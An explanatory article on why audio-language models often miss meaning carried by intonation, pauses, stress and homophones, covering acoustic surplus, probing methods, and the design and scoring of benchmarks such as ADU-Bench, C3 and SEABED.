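# Why audio-language models miss meaning carried by intonation, pauses and homophones

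## What a transcript leaves out of speech

Speech carries meaning in its sound as well as its words. "Really" said with a wide rise in pitch is a question or an expression of surprise, but drawn out in a flat, heavy voice it is a sneer. A transcript of only the words is the same in both cases, so a reader cannot tell which the speaker meant. Two such recordings, with the same words but different meanings, form a minimal pair.

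An audio-language model is a language model that takes speech as input directly, through an audio encoder, so it has access to the difference between the two recordings. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) describes that access as the promise of such models, but finds that some models from 2024 and 2025 behave much like systems that receive only a transcript. The reason is hard to tell from the answers. A model that treats the sneer as a question may have lost the tone of voice in its first stages, or it may represent the tone internally and still give the answer that the words alone would suggest.

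Acoustic cues don't map consistently onto meanings. Lai (2009), in *Perceiving surprise on cue words*, combined a corpus study with a listening experiment on "right" and "really", and found that pitch range (the distance between the lowest and highest pitch) was the best cue for surprise. A wider range also made listeners more inclined to hear "really" as a question, but it did not have this effect for "right", even where the two words had similar prosody. The meaning of a pitch pattern therefore depends on the word. The cues for irony are even less consistent. A literature search in *A novel task to evaluate irony comprehension and its essential elements* found 22 usable articles on the acoustics of irony, of which 16 reported slower speech and 12 reported greater intensity. On pitch, six found a lower voice and another six found a difference in range.

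### Prosody and its measurable parts

Prosody is the pitch, timing, loudness and voice quality of speech, as distinct from its words. Linguists call these properties suprasegmental, because they stretch over syllables and phrases while a vowel or a consonant fills a single segment. Each has a physical counterpart that software can measure:

- Fundamental frequency (F0) is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, in hertz. Listeners hear it as pitch.
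- Duration, in milliseconds, covers the length of sounds and of the silences between them.
- Intensity, in decibels, corresponds to loudness.
- Voice quality is what makes a voice breathy, creaky or tense. Its measures include jitter, which is irregularity from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, and the ratio of regular vibration to noise.

These four can yield many measurable features. In *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know*, Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke (2026) computed 41 features a hundred times a second from telephone calls, to help software detect when a speaker has finished. These include the slope of F0 over the last 300 milliseconds, the drop in energy and the time since the last pause. They also had to guard against a problem that recurs throughout this field, which is that some features identify the speaker better than the message. A person's average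 pitch barely changes within a turn, so it cannot mark where the turn ends, but a classifier can still rely on it if people with higher voices happen to take turns differently.

Intonation is the pattern of pitch over a phrase or sentence. "You're leaving already" is a statement if the pitch falls at the end and a question if it rises. *A Musical Approach to Speech Melody* restricts the word to pitch and uses prosody as the broader term that also covers duration and intensity, though writers often treat the two words as synonyms.

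A phrase boundary is a break between groups of words. Speakers mark it by lengthening the last word before the break, as *Syntactic and Prosodic Phrasal Alignment in Naturalistic Language* explains, and often by pausing after that word. Changes in pitch also help mark the boundary. *Affective Prosody and Its Impact on the Neurology of Language* gives an example in which the position of the break changes the meaning. In "Danny wrote to his friend from Dallas", a break after "wrote" keeps "his friend from Dallas" together, so the friend comes from Dallas. A break after "friend" means that Danny wrote from Dallas.

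Sentence stress is emphasis on a word that signals contrast, focus or new information. The same work gives the example "I did not take the book yesterday". Stressing "I" implies that somebody else took it, while stressing "yesterday" implies that the speaker took it on another day.

Homophones are another matter altogether. These are words that sound the same and differ in meaning, usually also in spelling, such as "wait" and "weight". No amount of attention to pitch or timing will reliably separate them; context has to do it, or spelling. Ma, Tao and Guo (2025), in *C3*, a bilingual test of spoken dialogue models, counted how common the raw material is in recorded conversation. About 7% of the English words had a differently spelled twin, and so did about 98% of the Chinese characters. (That is a count of possible confusions. Chinese speakers are obviously not in doubt about 98% of what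 they hear.)

Writing can convey some of what the words alone omit. *What Do Prosody and Text Convey* (Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) mentions commas, question marks, italics and emojis. A question mark shows that "Really?" is a question, and a comma can mark a phrase boundary, but English has no standard mark for a sneer. Punctuation also complicates experiments, because a question mark in the transcript reveals the answer that should come from the sound. Yadavalli and colleagues deleted full stops, commas and question marks before training classifiers to recognise questions.

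### Cascades and audio-language models

The older way to build a speech system is to connect separate programs in series. A speech recogniser turns the recording into text, a language model reads the text and writes a reply, and a synthesiser may then speak the reply aloud. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, calls this arrangement by its usual name, a cascade. Engineers can replace one part of a cascade without changing the others, and the language model works with text, as it did in training. But text is all the language model receives. Ma and colleagues left cascades out of their benchmark because transcription removes pauses, intonation and stress before the language model starts.

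An audio-language model replaces the string of characters with vectors, that is, lists of numbers. The recording passes through three components:

1. The encoder takes the audio as a series of short frames and computes from them a shorter sequence of vectors, which describe the sounds.
2. The projector, also called an adapter, converts those vectors into the form in which the language model receives its own word tokens. In Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, the projector is one linear map from lists of 1,280 numbers to lists of 4,096.
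3. The language model receives the converted vectors together with a written prompt, and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text.

Developers rarely train all this from scratch. According to *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025), they often freeze both the encoder and the language model, leaving their parameters unchanged, and train only the part that connects them. A typical system, described in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025), combines a frozen encoder called Mimi, an adapter with about 122 million parameters, and a language model that starts from Qwen2.5, which was trained on text. The adapter is meant to turn phonetic and acoustic detail into something "more text-like".

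Both designs are on sale. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* recommends gemini-3.8-live for voice agents and lists "native audio" and "affective dialog" among the model's features. The same page offers gemini-3.5-transcribe-live, which outputs only text and could serve as the first half of a cascade. "Native audio" describes how sound enters the model, so a buyer would have to test whether the answers depend on tone of voice.

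The way most encoders learn gives reason to doubt that they preserve intonation. Many come from speech recognisers, especially Whisper, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio. A recogniser is penalised during training on each piece of the transcript, and the penalty grows as the probability it gives to the correct piece falls. If "Really" spoken as a question and "Really" spoken as a sneer have the same target text, an encoder could map both recordings to identical vectors without increasing the penalty.

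*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) identifies this priority on words as the main obstacle to building a recogniser that also captures prosody. It adds a second objective that requires the system to reconstruct the spectrogram (a chart of the sound's energy by frequency and time), which penalises the system for losing acoustic detail.

An encoder trained to transcribe speech can still keep a good deal of prosody as a by-product, though how much is an empirical question. Timing and pitch help locate the boundaries between words, which matters for transcription. A final rise in pitch can also help a recogniser predict question marks if its training transcripts include them.

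### Acoustic surplus

Before anyone blames a model for missing a cue, it helps to know how much the cue was worth. Billa gives a measure of this. Let A be the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer to some question about the utterance. The acoustic surplus is

I(A;Y) − I(T;Y)

or, in words, the information about the right answer that the audio holds and the transcript does not. The symbol I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty has its own measure, entropy. For an answer whose possible values have probabilities p, the entropy H(Y) is the sum of −p log₂ p over those values, in bits. Mutual information is then a subtraction: I(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A), the uncertainty before hearing the audio minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

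Suppose a speaker says "Really", and the transcript leaves it equally likely that they were asking or sneering. The entropy is 1 bit, and the transcript does not reduce it. If the sound makes clear which was meant, the audio reduces the entropy to zero, so the surplus, meaning the information a listener gets from the audio beyond the transcript, is 1 bit.

Now put the word into a conversation that already makes the sneer 80% likely. The uncertainty left after reading is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits. The sound cannot remove more uncertainty than there is, so the surplus is at most 0.72 bits. Meanwhile a model that ignores the audio and always picks the likelier reading is right 80% of the time. The text-only baseline, the score a model reaches when given the transcript without the audio, climbs as the surplus shrinks:

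| Probability of the likelier reading, from the text | Largest possible surplus | Score without the audio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 50% |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 80% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 90% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 99% |

An accuracy of 80% therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which row the test sentences belong to. The figures are also upper limits, because real delivery is often unclear. If the text supports two readings equally, but a careful listener can identify the right one from the recording only 90% of the time, whichever reading the speaker intended, the surplus drops from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits.

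How much meaning a transcript leaves out depends on the question as well as the recording. The words of a news item are nearly always enough to identify its topic, but they may not show whether the newsreader was joking. Billa calls a task text-sufficient when the audio adds almost nothing to the transcript, as in factual questions and topic classification, and text-insufficient when the label depends on prosody that the transcript lacks, as in recognising emotion or sarcasm. The quality of the speech recogniser also matters, since a transcript with a crucial word wrong may no longer be enough to answer the question. On a text-sufficient task, a cascade and an audio-language model built on the same language model should give the same answers, including the same mistakes, and Billa's experiment tests that prediction.

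Even expressive prosody may not add information beyond the words, because some of it is predictable from them. *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text* (2023) treats this overlap as mutual information. In "Are you coming?", for example, the word order already marks the question, so a rise in pitch at the end mostly repeats that information.

If a recogniser computes the transcript T from the audio A alone, T cannot contain information about the answer that A lacks, so the surplus is never negative. Yadavalli and colleagues make the corresponding assumption that the audio fully determines the text. This assumption fails for homophones when a human who knows the intended word writes the transcript. If "wait" and "weight" are equally likely and the word is spoken in isolation, the recording provides 0 bits towards deciding between them and the correct spelling provides 1, so the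 surplus is minus 1 bit. A recogniser that has only the sound must guess the spelling, so the surplus returns to zero.

Nobody knows the true probabilities outside the textbook example, so researchers estimate them with trained classifiers. Yadavalli and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a text model, on transcripts of single English sentences, and fine-tuned the speech models Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 on the recordings. They used each classifier's average error, in bits, to estimate the uncertainty that remained given the text or the audio. By this estimate, the audio carried 0.20 bits more information than the text about sarcasm in television comedy, 0.46 bits more about emotion in podcasts, and 0.38 bits more about whether a podcast sentence was a question.

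Yadavalli and colleagues found that audio carried more than ten times as much information as text about sarcasm and emotion, but only 2.4 times as much about questions. They emphasise these ratios and conclude that prosody adds comparatively little to questions, which English also marks by grammar. Measured in bits, however, the sound provided almost twice as much information about questions as about sarcasm. Both were two-way choices with balanced classes, so each took about 1 bit to settle. The ratio for sarcasm is so high mainly because the text supplied only around 0.02 bits.

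An information gain of 0.20 bits is also small, about what one learns about a coin toss from an informant who is right three times in four. The figure may be low partly because the classifiers had only 690 sarcasm clips to learn from. A classifier's error overstates the true remaining uncertainty, so both terms of the subtraction are too low, and their difference can be wrong in either direction. A stronger text model than GPT-2 would probably shrink the surplus, and a stronger audio model would enlarge it. More context would also matter, because a reader can't tell whether "I really love this place!" is sarcastic on its own, but it may be obvious after three lines of complaints about the food.

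### Linear probes and the logit lens

The surplus describes what a recording offers. To find out what becomes of it inside a model, researchers mostly rely on two instruments.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states to test whether they contain some piece of information. A researcher runs labelled recordings through the model, saves the vectors at one layer, and trains the probe to predict the label, such as question or statement, from a weighted sum of those numbers. If the probe succeeds on recordings it was not trained on, the layer contains the information in an easily readable form. Some of a probe's success may occur even with an untrained network, because traces of the input remain in its internal states. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) therefore compares each probe with one trained on a randomly initialised encoder.

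Probing suggests that an encoder trained for transcription first makes prosody easier to recover, then discards much of it. Sharon and colleagues tried to reconstruct their prosodic features from successive layers of a recogniser's encoder, scoring each reconstruction by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The median was 0.33 on the raw input and rose to 0.53 after the first block of layers. By the final layer it had fallen to 0.20, although overall loudness was still recoverable at 0.71.

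*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for Whisper. When they probed for seven speaking styles, including whispering, laughing and sad speech, accuracy rose from about 50% at the first layer to above 80% at the last, with chance at 14%. Both the encoders and the probing targets differ between studies. Telling a whisper from a laugh is far easier than recovering exactly how someone's pitch moves, and a transcription encoder could plausibly keep the broad manner of delivery while losing the fine detail that separates a question from a statement.

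The logit lens needs no extra classifier. A language model's output layer converts its final internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the lens applies that layer to an intermediate state instead. Peng and Nuchged use it to compare the scores of words such as "question" and "statement" layer by layer. When Billa applied it to the audio positions in Ultravox, an open audio-language model, the last layer produced fragments of transcript, such as "the House of Commons in July" for a speaker who had mentioned the House of Commons and a date in April 1992.

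Both instruments can find information in a model that plays no part in its answers. Koduru and colleagues found that probes on the encoders of three audio-language models identified the speaking style 82 to 85% of the time at their best layer. When asked to describe the tone in words, the same models were right 20% (Qwen2-Audio, 2024), 23% (Chroma-4B, 2026) and 54% (Qwen2.5-Omni, 2025) of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they were trained on the seven labels while the models answered freely, and Qwen2.5-Omni was marked wrong for calling sad speech "sleepy". But this doesn't explain why Qwen2-Audio scored only about 1% on whispered speech. To show that a model uses a cue, researchers have to intervene by altering its internal state and checking whether the answer changes.

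## Building test sentences and scoring the answers

Testers can study how a model uses prosody without access to its internal states. They keep the words fixed, change how a speaker says them, and check whether the answer changes to match. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) uses this method to test voice agents that take actions for a caller. Each of its 183 items has one transcript and at least two recordings that differ only in delivery or background sound, so a system that uses only the transcript will act the same way on every recording of an item.

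The procedure has four steps: choosing words that allow two readings, recording both readings, confirming that listeners can tell them apart, and scoring the model's answers. A mistake at any step can make a model look better or worse than it is.

### Choosing words with two readings

The words of a test sentence have to allow both readings. "You're leaving already" works because it can be a statement or a question depending on intonation, whereas "Are you leaving already" is always a question. Ideally, people who saw only the transcript would split evenly between the readings, because if the text favors one, a model can gain points without using the audio.

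Linguistics textbooks are a convenient source of such sentences. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Open-ended Audio Dialogue Understanding for Large Audio-Language Models*, used them for the ambiguity section of ADU-Bench, a test of spoken dialogue, and wrote further examples by hand or with GPT-4. But a language model was probably trained on the textbook examples along with an explanation of both readings, so it may be able to reproduce that explanation whatever the recording sounds like.

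The two recordings should also differ only in prosody, which is hard to arrange even for single words. *Prosodic ABX* (2026) uses 15 English noun-verb pairs with the same sounds but different stress, like "PERmit" and "perMIT". In four of the pairs, a vowel also weakens, so a model could tell the words apart by the vowel instead of the stress.

### Recording both readings

Actors can deliver a line in several clearly different ways, but the standard collections of acted speech contain few different sentences. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) rejected two of these collections for that reason. Instead, they had a synthesiser speak each of 189 neutrally worded sentences in two contrasting emotions.

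Ordinary speakers are another option. Rajgarhia, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *SEABED*, a test of Southeast Asian speech, used recordings of Indonesian sentences with exactly two grammatical readings. The speakers had instructions to convey one reading or the other, and the instruction became the correct answer. (An instruction does not guarantee that the speaker carried it out.)

Researchers usually use synthetic speech because it is cheap and keeps the voice constant. For ADU-Bench, Gao and colleagues wrote their sentences in a markup language for synthesisers, using one tag to insert pauses and another to adjust intonation. Ordinary punctuation also works. In *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) produced deliberately faulty speech by using a comma to misplace a phrase boundary ("I dropped my, keys") and quotation marks around a word like "of" to misplace the stress.

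Synthesisers don't always produce the cue. When Ma and colleagues checked the synthetic speech for C3, they found that the English pauses and stresses and the Chinese pauses were poor, so they had people record those items instead. This improved the recordings, but the English stress items now have human voices while the intonation items mostly have synthetic ones. A difference between the two scores could therefore come from the voice as well as the cue.

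Comparisons of synthetic with human speech show that models can understand the synthetic words, but a test of prosody needs much more than that. Gao and colleagues made synthetic copies of 1,000 real recordings and saw no considerable difference in the models' scores. In *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), GPT-4o-Mini-Audio-Preview (2024) answered 95% of 100 maths questions correctly when a synthetic voice read them, and 95 to 97% when three people did. Those questions can be answered from the words alone, so they don't test whether the synthetic voice conveys meaning through prosody.

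In a more relevant check, Miller and colleagues replaced their synthetic sentences with human recordings. Each model's pattern of successes and failures stayed much the same, with rank correlations above 0.9. However, they tested emotion, which affects a whole utterance. A phrase boundary is more local, and a pause is only one of its marks. A tag that inserts silence may add none of the others, so a model that misses a boundary marked only by silence might still recognise one with all its marks.

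### Checking the recordings with listeners

A model's failure to recover the intended reading means little if people can't recover it either. *Hear2Act* (2026) reports a check in which listeners identified the speaker's intended state with 92% accuracy, on 100 utterances from each of two synthesisers.

Miller and colleagues played listeners one sentence and asked them to choose which of two replies suited the speaker's tone, so guessing would give 50%. Seven students scored between 54% and 72%, while one of the researchers scored 100% on 25 items. Google's Gemini-3-Pro (2025) scored 65.3% on the same task, slightly above the human median of 63%. Since most of the listeners also scored low, the model's score may reflect the recordings, or how well two written replies can capture a difference in tone, more than a failure of the model.

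The same researchers also built longer conversations in which the user becomes frustrated at a particular moment, and the right reply depends on what went wrong just before. People scored 88 to 94%, while no model scored above 54.5% when judging one conversation at a time, so unclear recordings can't explain the gap.

Even experts agree less on some cues than on others. Bamgbose and colleagues asked three professional linguists to mark errors in synthetic speech and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.73 for phrase boundaries, 0.66 for sentence stress and 0.47 for intonation. An intonation test therefore needs more listeners per recording than a pause test, and its builders should expect to discard more recordings.

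Rajgarhia and colleagues acknowledge that SEABED still lacks a human baseline and systematic human validation. So its best score on ambiguous sentences, 60.7% by Gemini 3.6 Flash (2026), could be far below human performance or fairly close to it.

### Forced choice or free answer

That 60.7% is for multiple choice. When the same model had to state the meaning in its own words, its accuracy was 49.4%. Answer options help a model by letting it rule out wrong answers and by hinting at what to look for. On a sample of the ambiguity questions, GPT-Audio 1.5 (2026) scored 28.2% with ten options but 56.5% with four.

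Giving the model both recordings helps even more. In one version of their task, Miller and colleagues gave the model both deliveries of a sentence and both replies, and asked it to match them. Guessing still yields 50%, but Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 91.0%. It could evidently distinguish the two deliveries, but it often failed to use the difference when it heard only one. A voice assistant always hears only one delivery, the one the caller intended.

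Free-form answers are closer to real use, but someone has to mark them. Having a person listen to each recording and read the reply is slow, so most benchmarks use a language model instead. The two best-known tests of spoken ambiguity show how much the scores then depend on the marking.

### ADU-Bench and its marking scheme

ADU-Bench (December 2024, revised in 2025) introduced tests of ambiguity from intonation, pauses, homophones and repetition in audio dialogue. Of its 20,715 dialogues, 1,390 test this ambiguity. For example, "What a perfect day for the beach" is sincere in an uplifted tone and a complaint in a disappointed one. These 1,390 dialogues are all synthetic, and annotators listened to them to verify that the ambiguity came across.

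The model receives the audio and replies freely. GPT-4 then reads the transcript of the recording, a reference answer and the model's reply, and gives a single mark from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and comprehensiveness. Because the order of the texts affects the mark, Gao and colleagues ran the marking twice, swapping the reference and the reply the second time, and averaged the results.

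They tested 16 systems, and GPT-4o (the audio preview of December 2024) came first on ambiguity with 6.87. A cascade of Whisper and GPT-4 came second with 5.54. Those totals are plain averages over the four types, which behave very differently:

| Type of ambiguity | Items | GPT-4o | Whisper + GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intonation | 395 | 7.04 | 4.19 |
| Pause | 250 | 5.22 | 5.11 |
| Homophone | 490 | 6.05 | 3.75 |
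| Repetition | 255 | 9.15 | 9.09 |

Repetition covers sentences such as "I saw a man saw a saw with a saw", which a careful reader can understand from the transcript. Both systems do well on these sentences, and excluding them lowers the average to 6.10 for GPT-4o and 4.35 for the cascade.

GPT-4o, which received the audio, did barely better on pauses than GPT-4, which received only a Whisper transcript. GPT-4o probably made little use of the pauses, although recordings with weak boundaries would produce the same result. Its large lead on intonation suggests that intonation had some influence on its answers. Its lead on homophones is surprising, since "wait" and "weight" sound alike to any system. It may have led because Whisper must choose one spelling, which leaves GPT-4 with the wrong word whenever Whisper chooses incorrectly.

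The marking scheme makes all these numbers hard to interpret. GPT-4 grades replies against the reference without receiving the recording, so it can't detect when a disappointed tone failed to come through. Its criteria don't include whether the reply picked the intended reading. They do include comprehensiveness, which a reply can satisfy by listing every possible meaning. Gao and colleagues report that GPT-4o often replied this way. An average score of 5 could come from a model that picks the right reading half the time, scoring 10 or 0, or from one that always hedges and scores 5. The first model either uses the sound at least sometimes or guesses, while the second may not use it at all.

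*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* has a stricter rule for partial credit. A system can earn it only for an action warranted by the recording it heard, not for the action that suits the other recording. The scorer still missed a form of hedging because it looked only at the first action. In eight cases, a system took the protective action first, such as putting a hold on a payment, and then made the payment anyway, and the scorer counted these as correct.

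The size of GPT-4o's lead also depends on which model judges the answers. The lead was 1.33 points with GPT-4 as judge, 0.91 with Llama-3-70B and 0.46 with Qwen-2-72B, though all three ranked GPT-4o first. Gao and colleagues compared the judges with people, who listened to the audio and chose between pairs of replies. GPT-4's choices matched theirs in 90 to 100% of the ambiguity comparisons. But those comparisons covered about 20 recordings, and none of the six pairings of systems included GPT-4o, so they can't confirm its lead over the cascade.

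### C3 and the trouble with 29 sentences

C3, the bilingual benchmark by Ma and colleagues, marks each answer right or wrong, which avoids the vagueness of a 0 to 10 scale. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, compare the text of the answer with a human-written reference, and the published score is the average of their results. The benchmark's weaknesses are in its prompts and its number of items.

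Some English prompts include a hint about the cue being tested. One pause item contains the statement "the sentence below with pause is hard to understand", followed by audio of "He saw the man / with glasses" and a question about what it means. Hints like this can raise scores. When Miller and colleagues told Gemini-3-Pro to concentrate on the user's emotion and prosody, its accuracy on single sentences rose from 55.2% to 65.3%.

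A second problem with the example is its reference answer, which includes the paraphrase "He saw the man, and he was wearing glasses". This is ambiguous because the second "he" could be either person. If breaks work as they do in "Danny wrote to his friend from Dallas", a break after "man" should also detach "with glasses" from the man and suggest that somebody used glasses to see him. Playing the recording to listeners would show which reading it conveys.

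The task is different in the Chinese items. In one, a single recording contains both versions of a sentence, and the model has to explain how they differ. Xiao Zhang must report on 5 May and Xiao Wang before 5 May, and only the position of the pause separates the two versions. This is arguably harder than interpreting one sentence, so the gap between the languages reflects the task as well as the language. In both languages, the phonological score also includes speaking items, in which the model must read a sentence aloud with the right prosody and people judge the result.

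GPT-4o-Audio-Preview (2024) had the best phonological scores, 53.45% in English and 29.73% in Chinese, but the test has only 29 English items and 37 Chinese ones. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for the English score is √(0.53 × 0.47/29), or about 9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way. Wilson's method, which suits small samples better, gives intervals of 36 to 70% for English and 17 to 46% for Chinese. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 385 items.

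These intervals don't include the disagreement between the judges. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 13 of the model's 29 English answers and GPT-4o accepted 18. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni (2025), DeepSeek-R1 accepted 11 and GPT-4o accepted 17, so GPT-4o seems to be more lenient in general, not just towards a closely related model. The choice of judge changed each score by five or six answers, while the two best models were only one or two answers apart, so C3's results don't show which of them handles English prosody better.

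Ma and colleagues checked the judges against three human experts and found correlations of about 0.87 or higher. These correlations cover each language's whole set of items, and only 29 of the 756 English items are phonological. Most of the others test either whether a pronoun refers to something or what it refers to, and those answers are probably easier to mark than the phonological ones.

### Scoring complete pairs

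Minimal pairs are better scored by pair than by recording, with a pair counted as correct only when both answers are right. Suppose each recording has two possible readings. A model that ignores the sound and always picks the reading that the text favours will be right about one recording in every pair, so it scores 50% by recording but 0% by pair. Random guessing also scores 50% by recording on average, but 25% by pair (½ × ½).

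| What the model does | Items correct | Complete pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the text | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Uses the cue in one pair in five, otherwise follows the text | 60% | 20% |
| Uses the cue every time | 100% | 100% |
| Detects the cue but reverses its meaning | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary accuracy can make a model seem better at using prosody than it is. The model in the third row got 60% of the items right but used the prosody in only a fifth of the pairs. More generally, a model that uses the cue in a share h of the pairs and follows the text in the rest gets (1 + h)/2 of the items and h of the pairs right. The last row is a reason to publish both figures, because a model that interprets every rising pitch as a statement has the same pair score as one that ignores pitch, but it needs a different fix.

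When a model answers in its own words, a reply that offers both readings must count as wrong. Otherwise, a model that always gave both would get every pair right without using the audio.

The chance of guessing correctly depends on how the recordings are presented. In some SEABED clips, one speaker says the sentence both ways, and the model must give the two meanings in order. If the model can work out that each meaning occurs once, it has only two orders to choose from and a 50% chance of guessing correctly. The 25% chance of getting both meanings right applies when the model receives the recordings separately and guesses independently for each.

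### Audio models as judges of prosody

GPT-4 in ADU-Bench and the two judges in C3 read only text. An audio-language model could in principle also check that a synthetic recording has the intended stress, or score the tone of a spoken reply. In 2026, several groups tested whether such models can do this.

*ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,175 pairs of recordings. For each pair, a model or person judges which recording better follows an instruction, such as stressing a given word, or calls a tie. On speaking rate, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) scored 88.9%, close to the 91.0% that people scored. On emphasis, it scored 49.7%, while people scored 85.7%. Choosing at random among the three answers would score 33.3%.

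Gemini 2.5 Flash made most of its errors on ties. When only one recording had the stress on the right word, it chose correctly 82.3% of the time. When neither did, it called a tie in only 19.3% of cases and otherwise picked a winner. This is the worst kind of error for someone building a test, because a model used as the judge would approve faulty recordings. The model also judged emphasis less accurately when both recordings had the same words (43.5%), as they always do in minimal pairs, than when the sentences differed (56.4%). People did about equally well on both.

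The order of the recordings can affect a model's verdict as much as their content does. SpeechJudge-7B (2025), a model trained to assess speech, tended to choose the second recording, and its accuracy shifted by an average of 29.4 points depending on whether the correct recording came first or second. Running each comparison in both orders exposes this bias. Averaging the two runs offsets the bias but doesn't make the individual verdicts more reliable.

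Newer models have not solved the problem. Bamgbose and colleagues tested four audio judges, including Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026), on 860 synthetic utterances, about half of which had errors that linguists had confirmed. They tried four styles of prompt, with and without a transcript. The judges were better at detecting faults in individual words than in prosody, and what they caught depended on the prompt. Many of the errors were deliberately blatant, so the judges would presumably miss more of the subtler ones. The linguists agreed only modestly on intonation, which also limits how well any judge could score on it.

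Validating an audio model as a judge takes more than a handful of clips. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) reports 48 comparisons between an audio model and human judges on the same recordings, with very few clips in each comparison. Only two differences were statistically significant under a paired test, and in both, one judge flagged all eight clips and the other flagged none. If two judges disagree on five clips, and every disagreement goes the same way, the probability of a split that lopsided by chance is still 2 × (½)⁵, or about 6%. Getting below the customary 5% requires at least six disagreements, even when they all go the same way.

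## Testing intonation: questions, surprise and sarcasm

To mark a model's answer about intonation as right or wrong, a tester has to know what the recording means. This can be hard to determine because no dictionary lists the meanings of English intonation patterns. A waitress can use the same rise in pitch to ask a question, express disbelief or introduce herself, and linguists still disagree about how many distinct patterns English has.

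### Pitch accents and boundary tones

Pierrehumbert and Hirschberg (1990), in *The Meaning of Intonational Contours in the Interpretation of Discourse*, describe a pitch contour as a series of high (H) and low (L) tones, with the voice moving between them. Each tone has one of three jobs:

- A pitch accent goes with a stressed syllable and makes its word stand out. A star shows which tone lines up with the stress, so H* is a peak on the syllable and L* is a dip. Some accents have two tones. In L*+H, the stressed syllable is low and the pitch climbs afterwards.
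- A phrase accent, written H or L, sets the pitch between the last pitch accent and the end of the phrase.
- A boundary tone, written H% or L%, comes at the very end.

"It's raining" can be a statement or a yes-no question, with the same words and the same stressed syllable. The plain statement has the contour H* L L%, in which pitch peaks on "rain" and then falls. The question typically has L* H H%, in which pitch dips on "rain", climbs afterwards and rises further at the end.

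Pierrehumbert and Hirschberg argue that these tones relate an utterance to the beliefs the speaker and listener already share. H* marks information as new, to be added to those beliefs. L* makes a word prominent without the speaker asserting anything about it, which suits a question because the speaker wants the listener to make the assertion. H%, unlike L%, signals that something else will complete the utterance, such as an answer or another sentence.

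Surprise and disbelief aren't on that list. On this theory, listeners infer them from the contour and the situation together. In an old Russian émigré joke that depends on this, a Bolshevik has to confess in public and reads out "I was wrong. And Stalin was right. I should apologize", but he gives every sentence the contour of a question, so listeners hear disbelief in words that read as a confession in a transcript.

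Context can even reverse what a contour implies about the speaker's beliefs. Pierrehumbert and Hirschberg give the example of "I'm having beef", spoken with a contour that rises, falls and rises again (L*+H L H%). A customer can say this sincerely when a waiter asks who ordered the veal. A vegetarian who has just received a plate of roast beef can use the same words and contour to reject the idea that they are having beef. A recording of the sentence alone could not show which was meant, so a test that included it would also have to supply the context.

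The size of a pitch movement affects meaning as well as its shape. Westera, Goodhue and Gussenhoven, in *Meanings of Tones and Tunes*, follow the linguist Robert Ladd in separating two layers of intonation. Linguistic intonation contrasts categories, such as H* and L*. Paralinguistic intonation varies by degrees, and so does its meaning, so if a high voice signals indignation, a higher voice signals more. The rise-fall-rise depends on both layers, because the same contour can convey either uncertainty or disbelief. Dilley and Brown (2007) report that when Hirschberg and Ward compared several phonetic cues in 1992, the size of the pitch movement had the most influence on which meaning listeners heard. A model that identified the contour but ignored its size would therefore confuse a doubtful speaker with an incredulous one.

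### One sentence in three contours

Westera and colleagues describe an experiment from 2016 in which people had to say "You like John" in response to three different remarks by a friend called Emma. The wording never changed, but each situation reliably produced its own contour:

| Situation | Speaker's aim | Contour | Movement of the pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma likes John but has just denied it | To contradict her | Contradiction contour | Starts high, drops to a low accent, rises at the end |
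| Emma fears she won't like anyone at a party that John will attend | To hint that she'll like John | Rise-fall-rise | Low on the accented syllable, then up, down and up again |
| Emma recently insulted John and now says she likes him | To express disbelief | Question rise | Low on the accented syllable, then up to the end |

All three contours end in a rise, but only the last one marks a question. A model that checked only whether the pitch rose at the end would treat the three recordings alike. To tell them apart, a model has to follow the pitch through the whole sentence, including the high start of the contradiction and the extra peak in the hint.

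Linguists had also described a special "incredulity contour", which is the rise-fall-rise with a larger pitch movement. In the scripted experiments reported in *Toward a Bestiary of the Intonational Tunes of English* (Wagner, 2018), speakers almost never used it. They nearly always expressed incredulity with the ordinary rise of a yes-no question. Their choices varied more when contradicting somebody, and some used a falling contour. A tester who synthesises speech with the incredulity contour may therefore be testing models on intonation that people rarely use. It's safer to give speakers a situation, as these experiments did, and record whatever they produce.

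### Rising statements and surprise

Someone who sees a visitor come in with an umbrella might say "It's raining?" with a final rise and expect an answer. Many theories treat the rise as a sign that the utterance is somehow incomplete, and Westera and colleagues show that this can cover quite different kinds of uncertainty. The speaker in the umbrella case isn't sure that it's raining, while an English tourist who orders "a black coffee?" in a French café knows what they want but isn't sure the waiter will understand.

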